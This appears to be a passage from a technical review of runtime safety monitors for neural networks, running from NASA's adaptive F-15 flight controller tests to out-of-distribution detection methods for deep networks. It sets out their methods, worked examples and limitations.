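In both runs, the scores reached their highest values after frame 100. They were higher for the damaged aileron than for the stuck stabilator, and the points lay further outside the boundary. Liu and colleagues considered the aileron loss more serious, so the order of the scores matched their expectation. With only two failures, though, this is weak evidence that a novelty score measures severity.

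The results show that a boundary fitted to normal data can detect an abrupt failure without any examples of failures. This is useful because nobody can list everything that might happen to an aircraft. Liu and colleagues judged the detector reasonably effective and accurate, but they gave no detection rate or false alarm rate. They reported that a large portion of the data from the aileron run fell outside the boundary, but not how many of the failure frames fell inside it.

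The two runs were also too short to establish a low false alarm rate. Together they contained about 200 frames from before the failures. Even if the detector had accepted all of them, its false alarm rate could still have been 1.5%, because a detector with that rate has about a 5% chance of accepting 200 independent frames. At 20 frames a second, that rate would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. Neighbouring frames are very similar, so 200 of them provide even less evidence than this calculation suggests.

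Forty seconds of normal flight also covers few of the conditions that an aircraft meets. In one flight simulated by Hageman and colleagues, the aircraft took 175 seconds to accelerate from 0.8 to 1.2 times the speed of sound. A boundary fitted to 40 seconds of such a flight could reject data from a healthy aircraft because it was flying at a different speed. Adding normal data from the whole flight range would reduce these false alarms, but it would also enlarge the accepted region, which might then include some failures.

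Another weakness in the fitting was that Liu and colleagues' version of SVDD has no slack for outliers. This works for clean simulated data, but one bad reading in a real flight recording could stretch the boundary.

Both simulated failures were sudden and permanent. A gradual fault would have been a harder test, because each reading might differ only slightly from the last. Neither run included a transient, so they could not show whether the filter separates transients from failures. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* reports that the detector filtered out transients effectively on the F-15 system, though the tests of its other monitors again used two simulated failures. Liu and colleagues also did not compare the detector with plain limits on each of the seven values. A stuck stabilator may change the derivative errors so much that a simple limit would have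 caught it as well.

### Making the detector fast enough

The time needed to fit an SVDD boundary usually grows with the cube of the number of nominal points, n. Liu (2005), in *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system*, reduced this to order n^(3/2) log n with a strategy she called "decompose and combine". With this strategy, doubling the data from 800 to 1,600 points makes the calculation take about three times as long instead of eight.

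Splitting the data greatly reduces the computation. If fitting a boundary to n points takes roughly n³ units of work, fitting one boundary to 800 points takes 512 million units. Fitting separate boundaries to 20 groups of 40 points takes 20 × 40³, or 1.28 million units, which is 400 times less, although the program must still combine the results.

Combining them is not trivial, because a point can lie inside the boundary of its own group and still help to determine the boundary of the whole set. For example, the smallest circle around a group with points at (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.9) has its centre at (0, 0) and a radius of 1, so the third point lies inside. If another group adds a point at (0, −3), the smallest circle around all four points passes through (0, 0.9) and (0, −3), and the other two points lie inside. A method that kept only the outermost points of each group would have discarded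 (0, 0.9), which is needed to determine the new circle.

Liu reported that the faster method made novelty detection feasible in real time. The speed matters most if the program refits the boundary during flight, for example to include newly accepted normal data. If engineers fit the boundary once on the ground, the calculation can be slow, because the aircraft needs only the stored support vectors.

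If the program refitted the boundary in flight and added every accepted reading to the nominal data, a slowly failing sensor could move the boundary a little at a time, and its readings might never count as novel. A faster algorithm makes such updates practical, but the designer must still decide which readings to count as normal.

### A confidence score for each output

Liu added a check at the output, the validity index, because an input filter can't show whether the network has learned enough to give a good answer. The index expresses how far to trust each prediction of the dynamic cell structure. The program calculates it from statistics it collects as the network adapts. According to Liu, the index effectively indicated poor fits where data were sparse or learning was inadequate.

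The index serves the same purpose as the error bounds that Leonard, Kramer and Ungar had added to radial basis function networks. The dynamic cell structure suits this approach because its nodes also cover local regions.

When a network learns online, its error statistics can be out of date for conditions it has not met recently. Suppose it has learned accurate corrections at several speeds, and the aircraft is then damaged while flying at the lowest of them. New examples soon reveal large errors at that speed, and the statistics there can reflect them. The nodes for higher speeds have had no new examples, so they may keep their old corrections and a good record from before the damage. If the pilot accelerates, an index based on that record would overstate the corrections' reliability. Discounting old statistics would help, but it would also discard useful evidence whenever nothing had changed.

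The validity index does not detect every bad output, because it measures the network against the data it learned from. With the exaggerating gyroscope, the network could have many consistent examples and fit them closely. A high index would then mean only that the network had learned the false response well.

### Watching the learning settle

The researchers also monitored the learning itself, using an idea from stability theory called a Lyapunov function. This function assigns each state of a system a number that is zero at the resting state, positive elsewhere, and never increases as the system moves. For a ball rolling in a bowl with friction, the ball's total energy is such a function. If engineers can find one for a learning network, they know that its errors will not grow without limit.

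Suppose the monitor calculates the square of the error in the learning rule from the opening section. With a gain of 0.1, each error is 0.9 times the last. A failure that produces an error of 5 raises the monitor's value from 0 to 25. The value then falls by 19% a frame and is below 0.001 after 50 frames. With a gain of 2.1, each update would overshoot and multiply the error by −1.1. The monitor's value would then rise by 21% a frame, which would reveal unstable learning long before the numbers became implausibly large.

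The dynamic cell structure is more complicated, because its nodes move and their connections change. Liu and colleagues built four functions that compare distances between nodes in the network with distances in the training data. Each reflects a different part of the learning process. Without them, an engineer would have had to inspect several dozen graphs to judge whether the network was learning properly.

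Liu and colleagues tested the four monitors on the same two failures as the SVDD filter. None of the monitors showed a prominent spike before the stabilator stuck, and all four spiked at frame 100. Their values approached zero within about 50 frames, or two and a half seconds. After the aileron loss, the values took longer to settle. The researchers interpreted the spikes as periods when the network's output deserved much less confidence, and the return towards zero as a sign that the network had adapted to the damage.

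A spike alone is therefore not a reason to stop the learning, because the controller was built to adapt to real failures and the network has to change quickly when one occurs. The length of the spike is more informative. Yerramalla (2005), in *Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks*, developed a way to predict how many learning cycles the network would need to return to a stable state after a disturbance of a given size. In the simple example above, an error of 5 needs 38 frames to fall below 0.1, and an error of 10 needs 44. If the monitor were still high after several hundred frames, an engineer would have reason to suspect the learning algorithm or the data.

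Yerramalla also proved that learning converges within a bounded time, but only for training data that don't vary. An aircraft's data change throughout a flight, so he used real-time monitors for that case. *Stability monitoring and analysis of learning in adaptive systems* (Yerramalla, Cukic and colleagues, 2006) described the stability of the adaptation as a heuristic measure of its reliability, so the monitors can provide evidence of good learning but can't guarantee it. Yerramalla used receiver operating characteristic curves to show the trade-off between missed instability and false alarms, which the SVDD tests on the two failure runs had left out.

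### Why one monitor was not enough

*Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* concludes that no single aspect of an adaptive system is likely to be a reliable indicator of correct operation. For example, several seconds after the stabilator sticks, the readings still differ from those of a healthy aircraft, so an SVDD filter fitted to healthy flight continues to score them as novel. An engineer who saw only these scores might conclude that the controller was in trouble. By then the stability monitors have returned almost to zero because the network has adapted, so an engineer who relied on them alone might not know that the aircraft was damaged.

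The choice of monitor also depends on how the network learns. The 2006 study used the Lyapunov monitors for incremental learning, in which the network trains on one new point each control cycle. Those monitors are designed to be very sensitive to rapid changes. The study found them unsuitable for learning from a buffer of data and used the validity index instead.

Several monitors can all miss the same fault. When the gyroscope exaggerates by 20%, the learning can still settle and the validity index can still be high, so only the input filter could raise an alarm. It will do so only if the false response falls outside the nominal region. If engineers have widened that region to avoid false alarms at other speeds and altitudes, the false response may well fall inside it.

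Liu and colleagues expected a verification engineer, not the monitors, to judge whether the network had adapted to a simulated failure well enough to meet the aircraft's safety requirements. The engineer would also consider alternative designs and make recommendations to a safety board. An engineer can do this between test flights, but in the air the controller has to respond to an alarm within seconds.

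## From an alarm to a safe action, 2003 to 2026

As a first precaution, NASA flew the modified F-15 in the summer of 2003 with the online network learning but sent none of the learned corrections to the controller, so a bad correction could not move a control surface. The aircraft recorded the corrections and transmitted them to the control room, according to Williams-Hayes (2004), in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System*.

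The engineers knew by 2001 that the pre-trained network described the wrong engine nozzles, but they chose not to retrain it so that the system could detect the error during these flights. During a 15-second automatic manoeuvre, the first usable estimate arrived after about four seconds, and the online network began to correct the error. In two such manoeuvres, the estimated corrections to the main pitching derivative were 0.0025 and 0.0024, each more than half its original value. The corrections to one of the force derivatives agreed less well, at 0.0017 and 0.0030.

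Williams-Hayes then put the corrections into a simulator. The predicted pitch handling improved from Level 2 to Level 1, the best grade on the military scale. No pilot had flown with the corrections connected.

The first-generation controller also had a safety monitor for its derivatives. The monitor scaled them to between 0 and 1, combined them into checksums for each group and compared these with stored values. One large error, or a smaller one that lasted for a set number of frames, would return the aircraft to conventional control. If each checksum was a plain sum, two opposite errors in the same group could cancel out.

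The SVDD filter's published results come from simulation, and there is no evidence that it ever flew. NASA's flight reports describe the checks on both generations of the controller, and SVDD is not among them.

### The network that flew in control

The second-generation controller began its flight demonstration in early 2006, according to Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues. It no longer estimated derivatives. Instead, it compared the aircraft's motion with a reference model of how the aircraft should respond, and neural networks added corrections to the commands for pitch, roll and yaw. Each correction was a sum of inputs multiplied by weights, which the software updated 80 times a second:

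change in weight = −G × (error × input + L × |error| × weight) × time step

Here G sets the speed of learning, and L sets how strongly the weight is pulled back towards zero. If the input stays at 1, L is 0.5 and the error stays positive, the weight moves towards −2 and stops there, because the two terms in the brackets then cancel. A lasting error therefore cannot make the weight grow without limit, but the weight may still grow enough to cause trouble.

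The engineers limited the weights and added dead zones, ranges of small errors that the network ignored. They set the dead zones at 120% of the errors they observed while flying moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator with no failures (Bosworth, *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*).

A dead zone withholds ordinary data from learning and lets the network learn from large errors, which is almost the opposite of an SVDD filter, which withholds unusual data. This suits a controller meant to adapt to damage, and it reduces the danger Jacklin and colleagues described, that a network will learn from sensor noise when nothing is wrong. A dead zone does not protect against a faulty sensor that produces large errors. The F-15 relied on checks at the output for that.

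### An alarm at 6 g

The learning software ran on a single research computer, so the engineers put the safety monitors in the computers of the aircraft's flight control system, which had four redundant channels. They worried most about a hardover, a fault in which the network commands a rapid and sustained movement of a control surface. The pilots required that disengaging the network change the vertical acceleration by no more than 2 g from trimmed flight, and the sideways acceleration by no more than 0.5 g.

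One monitor returned control to the conventional system if the aircraft left set limits, such as an angle of attack between −4 and 12 degrees or an altitude between 15,000 and 35,000 feet. In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009) simulated a hardover that pitched the nose up. The monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried the acceleration to about 10.5 g. In a similar test of roll, the sideways acceleration never reached its limit, so the monitor did not disengage the network. The engineers judged both responses unacceptable.

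They added a second monitor, the floating limiter, which checked the network's command before the aircraft had time to respond. The limiter kept a window around the command and moved it slowly to follow the command. Inside the window, the command could change as quickly as the control surfaces could move. If the command reached the edge, the limiter held it there, started a timer and stopped the network from learning. If the command was still at the edge when the timer ran out, the conventional system took over. A command that went beyond a fixed outer range disengaged the network immediately.

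A simplified example uses round numbers close to those for the pitch axis after a failure. Suppose the window extends 50 degrees per second squared on either side of the command, can move by 60 degrees per second squared each second, and has a 0.1-second timer. If a fault makes the command jump from 0 to 250, the limiter passes 50 at once and 56 by the time the timer runs out, so the aircraft never receives most of the faulty command.

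If a fault raises the command by only 40 units a second, the command never reaches the edge of the window, because the window can move just as fast. The command takes seven and a half seconds to reach an outer limit of 300. The floating limiter has the same weakness against slow faults as a novelty filter that keeps updating its definition of normal, although the fixed limits on the aircraft's state may catch the fault earlier.

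The network should also stop learning while the limiter holds a command back. The aircraft doesn't receive the full command, so an error remains, and learning from that error would make the network issue stronger commands.

| Simulated hardover | Peak vertical acceleration without floating limiter | With floating limiter |
|---|---|---|
| Nose-up command | about 10.5 g | about 2.3 g |
| After a canard failure | 11 g | about 2.5 g |
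| After the left stabilator locked | 8.5 g | about 2.5 g |

In the case of the canards, small movable surfaces ahead of the wings, the predicted load on the forward fuselage exceeded 200% of its design limit without the floating limiter and stayed well below 80% with it. Larson and colleagues repeated the test with the fault at every half-second of a manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 runs. Timing matters because a command that is harmless in level flight may overload an aircraft that is already turning hard.

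The limiter was sometimes too sensitive, and the apparent false alarm rate depended partly on the stick movements used in the simulation. With the largest simulated failures, the limiter could disengage the network within a few frames of the network being switched on. This happened in runs with pre-programmed stick movements. The engineers overcame it by using recordings of a human pilot, who compensated for the reduced stability.

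The team also tried to put a model of the structural loads on board as a monitor, but it needed more memory than the flight control processor had. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues later concluded in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that the model would not have been accurate enough anyway. The engineers had to adjust its limits after comparing them with flight measurements, and if the model had been on board, each adjustment would have meant changing and retesting the flight software. They used the model on the ground instead, to plan flights and to watch the loads from the control room.

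### What the flights found

In the 2006 flights, software simulated two kinds of failure. It either locked the left stabilator or changed how the canards responded to angle of attack, which made the aircraft less stable in pitch. Two pilots flew in formation, tracked a target aircraft with a gun sight, and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is excellent and 10 means loss of control.

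Their ratings were mixed. The table gives some from the tracking task, with the rating for getting onto the target followed by the rating for staying on it.

| Pilot and failure | Network off | Network on |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot A, largest canard failure | 4 and 3 | 3 and 2 |
| Pilot B, same failure, sideways control | 5 and 3 | 6 and 4 |
| Pilot A, stabilator locked at its normal position | 5 and 4 | 3 and 4 |
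| Pilot B, stabilator locked two degrees away, pitch control | 2 and 2.5 | 5 and 6 |

With only two pilots, one-point differences could come from the pilot or the order of the tests, but the change from 2.5 to 6 is harder to explain that way. Pilot A also noticed that handling in formation improved markedly after the first 30 seconds, and the recorded weights had changed significantly over the same period. A network that improves handling after 30 seconds may still make it worse until then.

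None of the output limits is designed to detect this kind of harm, because a correction can be small and smooth and still make the aircraft harder to fly. The limits protected the structure and the crew from violent commands, and the pilots had to judge subtler effects on handling. NASA later flew a revised controller, which did better after control-surface failures than both the earlier network and the aircraft without adaptation.

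Bosworth measured stability directly in flights with the canard failure and found that the network clearly improved it. At a severe setting, the control loop with the network could lose about 44% of its gain, meaning its strength of response, before becoming unstable, compared with only about 18% without the network.

But the weights did not settle. Bosworth had the pilot fly a full series of manoeuvres and then repeat the last one, in which the stick moves back and forth at increasing speed. During the repeat, the weights kept changing and one reached its limit. The aircraft then followed the reference model more closely than before, which counted as an improvement by the network's measure. But the higher gain also reduced the margin against instability at high frequencies, and Bosworth warned that further increases might make the aircraft's structure vibrate.

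The network learned only from its tracking error and had no measurement of the stability margin. A monitor that checked the tracking error would have shown an improvement while the margin shrank. The limit on the weights was the only protection that acted on the cause. Larson and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem in a piloted simulator test without any failure. Four of the yaw weights kept growing throughout the test, though they stayed very small.

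### Error bars on the network's output

NASA's Confidence Tool was meant to show how well a network has learned, which a limit on a command does not take into account. Gupta and Schumann's *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers* describes how the tool places an error bar around each output. It uses the training history to calculate a probability distribution over the possible weights, rather than treating each weight as a single number. It then uses the spread of the weights to calculate the spread of the output. If the errors follow a bell curve, the correct value should lie within the error bar 95% of the time.

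The calculation is simple for a toy network that multiplies its input by one weight. Suppose the weight has an initial standard deviation of 2 and the training values contain noise with a standard deviation of 1. Then

1 ÷ variance of the weight = 1/4 + sum of the squared training inputs

After four examples with an input of 1, the standard deviation of the weight is about 0.49. The error bar is ±0.95 for a new input of 1 and ±4.8 for an input of 5, because the input multiplies any error in the weight. After 100 examples, the error bars shrink to about ±0.2 and ±1.

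The toy version also has a serious fault. Its error bar depends on how many examples the network has seen but not on how badly it predicted them, so the bar would keep shrinking even after damage to the aircraft made the predictions wrong.

NASA's tool responded to damage in simulation. Gupta and Schumann compared an undamaged F-15 with two cases in which a control surface stuck. The error bars were much wider after the failures, and widest in the case closest to the limit of stability, where the network's output also oscillated widely. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues simulated a canard failure and found that the error bar widened sharply at first, then narrowed as the pilot made further control movements and the network adapted.

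This is hard to turn into an automatic action. The bar is widest just after a failure, so a rule that disengaged the network whenever the bar was wide would remove it when the aircraft may need it most. A safer rule might limit the size of the correction while the bar is wide and disengage the network only if the bar fails to narrow. The designer would still have to choose how long to wait, and these simulations include too few failures to show how long that should be.

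### A trusted controller in reserve

The F-15's return to conventional control is an example of a simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). The design combines a complex controller that performs well but is hard to verify, a simple controller that engineers can verify thoroughly, and a switch between them. The complex controller may do anything as long as the simple one could still recover. Sha cited the Boeing 777, which had a backup based on the proven control laws of the 747.

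The switch must therefore act on where the fallback can still recover, not on where the damage begins. Suppose a cart must stop before a wall, its simple controller brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and the monitor takes half a second to react. The cart needs

speed × 0.5 + speed² ÷ (2 × 2)

metres to stop. At 4 metres a second this is 6 metres, and at 8 metres a second it is 20. A monitor that raises the alarm 3 metres from the wall detects the danger correctly and can't prevent the crash. The F-15's limit on acceleration failed in the same way, because it ignored the momentum the aircraft already had.

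For a more complicated system, Sha used Lyapunov functions to define the recoverable region. Engineers find such a function for the simple controller and choose a level below which every state is within the system's physical limits. Because the function never increases under the simple controller, a system that switches to that controller while below the level stays within the limits. The proof holds only if the model of the system is right. A damaged aircraft may have a much smaller recoverable region than the engineers calculated.

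### Safety cages for cars

A monitor can also limit a command without replacing the controller. Heckemann and colleagues proposed a safety cage for cars in *Safe Automotive Software* (2011). They were concerned that driving software was becoming too complex to verify fully, and that there would no longer be a human driver to correct it. The cage surrounds the complex function with simpler software that keeps the car's behaviour within safe bounds.

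For example, a car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared and has an obstacle 40 metres ahead must travel no faster than 20 metres per second, ignoring reaction time. If the network outputs 25, the cage passes on 20. The network still steers and sets any speed below that limit, so a false alarm delays the car slightly instead of causing a full handover.

The bounds must change with the situation. A fixed limit of 20 metres a second would be too slow on an empty motorway and far too fast 10 metres from a pedestrian. The cage therefore needs its own information about the road, and errors in that information can make it unsafe. If a sensor reports the 40-metre gap as 60 metres, the cage allows about 24.5 metres a second. At that speed the car needs 60 metres to stop, but it has only 40.

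### Keeping a taxiing aircraft on the centreline

Cofer, Amundson and colleagues (2020) combined several of these ideas in *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing*. Their neural network used camera images to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and that line. A conventional controller used the estimates to steer. The researchers added several different monitors around the network and used formal methods to generate critical parts of the safety software. The design followed ASTM F3269, an industry standard for containing complex aircraft functions that engineers can't verify by the usual methods.

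Suppose the network wrongly reports that the aircraft is exactly on the centreline. This output is steady and within a sensible range, so it passes the range and rate limits. Only a comparison with another source, such as satellite positioning, or a check on the image itself could reveal the error.

A taxiing aircraft, unlike a flying one, can stop as a fallback, but the alarm must come early. If the aircraft travels at 10 metres a second with its heading 10 degrees off, it moves sideways by about 1.7 metres a second. Braking at 2 metres per second squared takes 25 metres, during which it moves another 4.3 metres sideways. If it has 8 metres of pavement to spare on that side, the brakes must come on within about two seconds. If the heading is only 2 degrees off, they can wait about 20 seconds.

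The demonstration showed that the parts of the architecture can work together and could keep the aircraft safe despite defects in the network. It did not establish how often they would fail in service. Estimating that rate depends on how many kinds of weather, lighting and pavement the tests include, and on whether the monitors fail in the same conditions as the network.

### Failures during the handover

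Switching to a fallback controller can be dangerous even if the fallback is safe on its own. With the F-15's left stabilator locked four degrees from its normal position, the right stabilator had to move three degrees further and each aileron more than five and a half degrees to balance the aircraft. A controller that takes over in this state has to correct the same imbalance. Bomben and colleagues found the disengagements they flew benign, but they ruled out testing larger stabilator failures because a sudden return to the conventional system might have disturbed the aircraft too violently. Fading out the network's correction would make the switch less abrupt, but it would also leave a suspect command in place for longer.

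Repeated switching is another danger. When a fallback brings the system back to normal, the monitor's score drops. Under a simple rule, the network then regains control and may cause the same problem again. Switching between two controllers can even make a system unstable when each is stable on its own. For example, suppose a system's state is two numbers, (x, y). At each step, one controller changes them to (2y, 0) and the other to (0, 2x). Either controller, used alone, brings both numbers to zero within two steps. But if they alternate, starting with the second, (1, 0) becomes (0, 2), then (4, 0), then (0, 8), and the values grow without limit.

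Designers can prevent this by requiring a much lower score for returning to the network than for leaving it, or by making the handover permanent until a person resets it. On the F-15, engaging the network with a failure selected took up to 14 switch and button actions, and the control room confirmed each selection, so rapid switching was very unlikely. Such a manual process would suit a driverless car poorly, because the car might have to stop in traffic and wait for help after every false alarm.

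A monitor that uses the same sensor as the network can be misled by the same sensor errors. The F-15 engineers doubted their measurements of sideslip, the angle at which the aircraft moves sideways through the air. Larson and colleagues describe test settings that let the network use the signal from the nose boom, a filtered version of that signal, a value from the central computer or an estimate. If the boom were bent, its raw and filtered signals would agree, but both would be wrong. An independent check needs a different sensor, or a physical relation between measurements that the fault would violate.

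### What regulators ask for

In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for monitoring of both inputs and outputs. A system should check whether its inputs lie within the range and distribution for which its performance is guaranteed. It should also check whether its outputs stay within their specified performance limits, and report deviations to its users. Fixed limits can be used to check the range, but checking the distribution requires something closer to novelty detection. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, a step towards making such guidance part of its regulatory system.

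The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety is a plan for developing assurance methods and does not prescribe a particular monitor. It proposes treating learned AI, which stays fixed in operation, differently from learning AI, which continues to change.

For cars, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI to the existing functional safety standards. It covers the design of both the network and the system around it, including measures to contain errors and to monitor safety once the vehicle is in use. The standard sets no universal threshold or false alarm rate, because each manufacturer has to argue that its measures are adequate for the hazards of its own vehicle.

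EASA's concept paper covers networks whose weights are fixed before approval. It does not cover a controller like the F-15's, which changes its weights in flight, even if all its outputs pass through a limiter.

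## Monitors for deep neural networks, from 2016

The SVDD boundary for the F-15 had to cover seven values per reading. A colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million, and the distance between two photographs doesn't reliably show whether they are of the same thing. If the sun comes out and raises every value by 10 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the squared distance from the original picture is 3,000,000 × 10², or 300 million. If a fallen tree covers 1% of the picture and changes the values there by 50, the squared distance is 30,000 × 50², or 75 million. A sphere centred on the original picture and large enough to include the sunnier one would therefore also include the one with the tree.

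A plain sphere also scores its centre as the most normal picture of all, even though the centre is roughly an average of the nominal pictures, a grey blur that no working camera would produce. A kernel can bend the boundary, but only if the nominal pictures lie close enough together to mark out the region between them, and no collection is that dense in three million dimensions. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, considers it impossible to build a compact set directly on pixel values.

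Researchers tried three ways around this. Some kept the monitor at the input but trained a second network to learn what normal pictures have in common. Others moved it to the network's inner layers, where a few dozen or a few hundred numbers summarise the picture's content. The third approach uses only the network's output and needs the least computation.

### Rebuilding the input

Simple image processing still catches some faults. According to Ferreira and colleagues, engineers can compare the noise and lighting in a camera's images with those in normal images, and have found water droplets in driving images this way. These checks work well for sensor defects and changes in the weather, but they miss new kinds of object.

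An autoencoder is a neural network that squeezes its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. Engineers train it on nominal data, so it learns to rebuild only that kind of data well. The monitor's score is the reconstruction error,

error = Σ (original value − rebuilt value)²

and it rejects an input whose error exceeds a threshold set during training.

A toy autoencoder for two measurements that are normally equal could store only their average and output it twice. It rebuilds (3, 3) perfectly. It turns (3, 1) into (2, 2), with a squared error of 1² + 1² = 2, so the monitor can detect that the measurements differ even though both values are ordinary. It also rebuilds (300, 300) perfectly, so an autoencoder can miss an extreme input that follows the usual pattern. A large autoencoder may also have learned to copy simple shapes so well that it rebuilds objects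 absent from its training data.

A second design fits an outlier detector to the compressed numbers instead of using the error. The detector could catch (300, 300), because its stored average of 300 is far from the usual 3.

Researchers have used reconstruction to detect unexpected conditions, such as a change in the weather, before a simulated self-driving car misbehaved. It is more likely than simple image processing to detect familiar objects with unusual features. It also works without access to the monitored network, so a separate team can build it. However, Ferreira and colleagues point out that two networks trained on the same data may learn different features. The autoencoder may fail to rebuild a picture that the main network handles easily, or rebuild one that the main network gets wrong. Reconstruction also requires running a second network on every input.

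### When foreign images look more likely

Bishop's proposal to distrust a network where the training data are sparse seemed to suit deep generative models, which learn the density of images and can produce new ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They used a model called Glow, which turns an image into a point under a standard bell curve through a chain of reversible steps, so it can calculate the image's density exactly. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as dogs and trucks, and then gave it photographs of house numbers from a collection called SVHN.

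They reported the scores in bits per dimension, which is

−log₂(density) ÷ number of values in the image

so a lower score means a more likely image. They ran the same test with a model trained on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and handwritten digits (MNIST) as the foreign images.

| Glow trained on | New images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 objects | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
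| Clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

In both cases the model assigned a higher likelihood to the foreign images than to familiar ones. For the house numbers, the difference was 1.075 bits for each of an image's 3,072 values, which makes their density about 2^3,300 times higher. A monitor that rejected the least likely images would have rejected dogs and trucks and accepted the house numbers.

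Other kinds of density model had the same problem, including PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it. The gap appeared throughout training, and averaging five separately trained Glow models barely changed it. Images of one uniform colour scored lowest, at 0.589 bits.

The explanation starts with the spread of the data. Suppose a model has learned a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 4. Leaving out a constant, the log density of a value x is −x²/8, which averages −4/8, or −0.5, over the training data. Foreign data with the same mean but a variance of 1 have a higher average, −1/8, or −0.125. The difference is 0.375 per value, which adds up to more than 1,100 over 3,072 values.

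Nalisnick and colleagues derived a similar result for a simplified version of Glow. When two kinds of image have the same mean, the difference in their average log density is approximately

½ × curvature of the log density × (foreign variance − training variance)

added up over all the values. The curvature is negative, so the less varied images score higher. The house numbers did have the smaller variance. Summed over the picture, it was 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 in the three colour channels, compared with 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for the CIFAR-10 photographs. The average colours were also close enough for the formula to apply roughly. As a check, the researchers made images greyer, which reduces their variance, and the likelihood rose.

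Reversing the rule to reject the most likely images would not work in general. A Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to the CIFAR-10 photographs, so the reversed monitor would fail to reject them.

It may be better to reject inputs whose likelihood scores are either unusually high or unusually low. In a standard bell curve with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly every sample lies between 53 and 58 units away from it. An input at the centre would therefore get the highest score despite being unlike the data. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) attributes this explanation, known as typicality, to several groups. A two-sided test would still miss a foreign image whose likelihood happened to be ordinary.

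### Comparing two densities

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, blamed the background. They found that the likelihood of the clothing pictures had a correlation of 0.85 with their share of black pixels. Black pixels are easy to predict, and digits have more of them in the background than shirts do.

Their remedy uses a second density model, trained on copies of the training data in which random changes, typically to 10% to 20% of the values, have destroyed the objects but left the general statistics. The score is

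log density under the full model − log density under the background model

If an image's background and object are independent, and both models give the background the same likelihood, the background terms cancel in the ratio. Suppose the full model gives a shirt log-likelihoods of −300 for the background and −900 for the object, while the background model gives −300 and −1,100. The score is −1,200 − (−1,400), or 200. A digit might get −150 for the background and −500 for the object from both models, for a score of 0. The ratio then ranks the shirt as more normal, even though the digit has the higher plain log-likelihood, at −650 against −1,200.

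Ren and colleagues also built a test from bacterial DNA, because a classifier of bacteria will receive DNA from species that were unknown when it was trained. They cut genomes into pieces of 250 letters, trained on 10 classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and tested with 60 classes discovered after 2016. The table gives the AUROC.

| Familiar data | Foreign data | Plain likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
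|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 objects | House numbers | 0.095 | 0.931 |
| Known bacteria | Later discoveries | 0.626 | 0.755 |

The ratio fixed the failure on images, where the foreign data look nothing like the familiar data. The bacteria are a harder and more realistic test. A monitor set to catch 80% of the new bacteria would still have raised false alarms on about 47% of the known ones. Detection was easier for bacteria that were genetically further from the training classes, so the monitor was weakest on close relatives of those classes, which are the easiest to misidentify.

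*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* criticizes the method for needing extra training and a background model suited to each type of data. For DNA, randomly changing letters destroys the meaningful patterns, but other data may need a different kind of corruption. The designers also have to choose how much to corrupt the data. Ren and colleagues chose the amount using a different set of foreign data, though they showed that simulated outliers could be used instead. When in use, the monitor runs two density models in addition to the network it protects.

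### Distance between features

A classifier's last hidden layer already contains a short description of the picture. Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far this description lies from those of the training classes. Call the layer's values f, the average for class c in the training data μ_c, and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the class is

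d² = (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

and the monitor uses the distance to the nearest class.

The matrix corrects two faults of ordinary distance. It divides each feature by its natural spread, which SVDD leaves to the engineers, and it accounts for correlation. Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the mean by ordinary distance, but the squared Mahalanobis distance d² is about 1.05 for the first and 20 for the second, because features this strongly correlated rarely take values as far apart as 1 and −1.

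The full method also changes the input slightly to bring it closer to the nearest class, which helps to separate familiar from foreign inputs. It then uses a weighted combination of distances from several layers, and fitting the weights requires examples of both acceptable and abnormal data. The basic distance needs little computation beyond the network's own, but changing the input requires working backwards through the network and then running it again.

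The method assumes that each class's features follow a bell curve. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes a check on this assumption, in which classifying images by the nearest class average did about as well as, or better than, the network's normal output. *E-ADDA* (2022) quotes Lee and colleagues' own comparison, in which the method had an accuracy of 95.75% and the network's plain confidence 85.06%. Even if the assumption holds, foreign data may not lie far from the known classes. In the tests by Ren and colleagues, the AUROC was 0.942 for digits among clothing but only 0.525 for the new bacteria, barely better than guessing. They suggested that the known and new bacteria were too closely interlaced on the family tree for their features to separate.

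The technique is still used on much larger networks. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) applies it to the internal features of a language model to flag prompts that differ from a set of legitimate ones.

### Recording activation patterns

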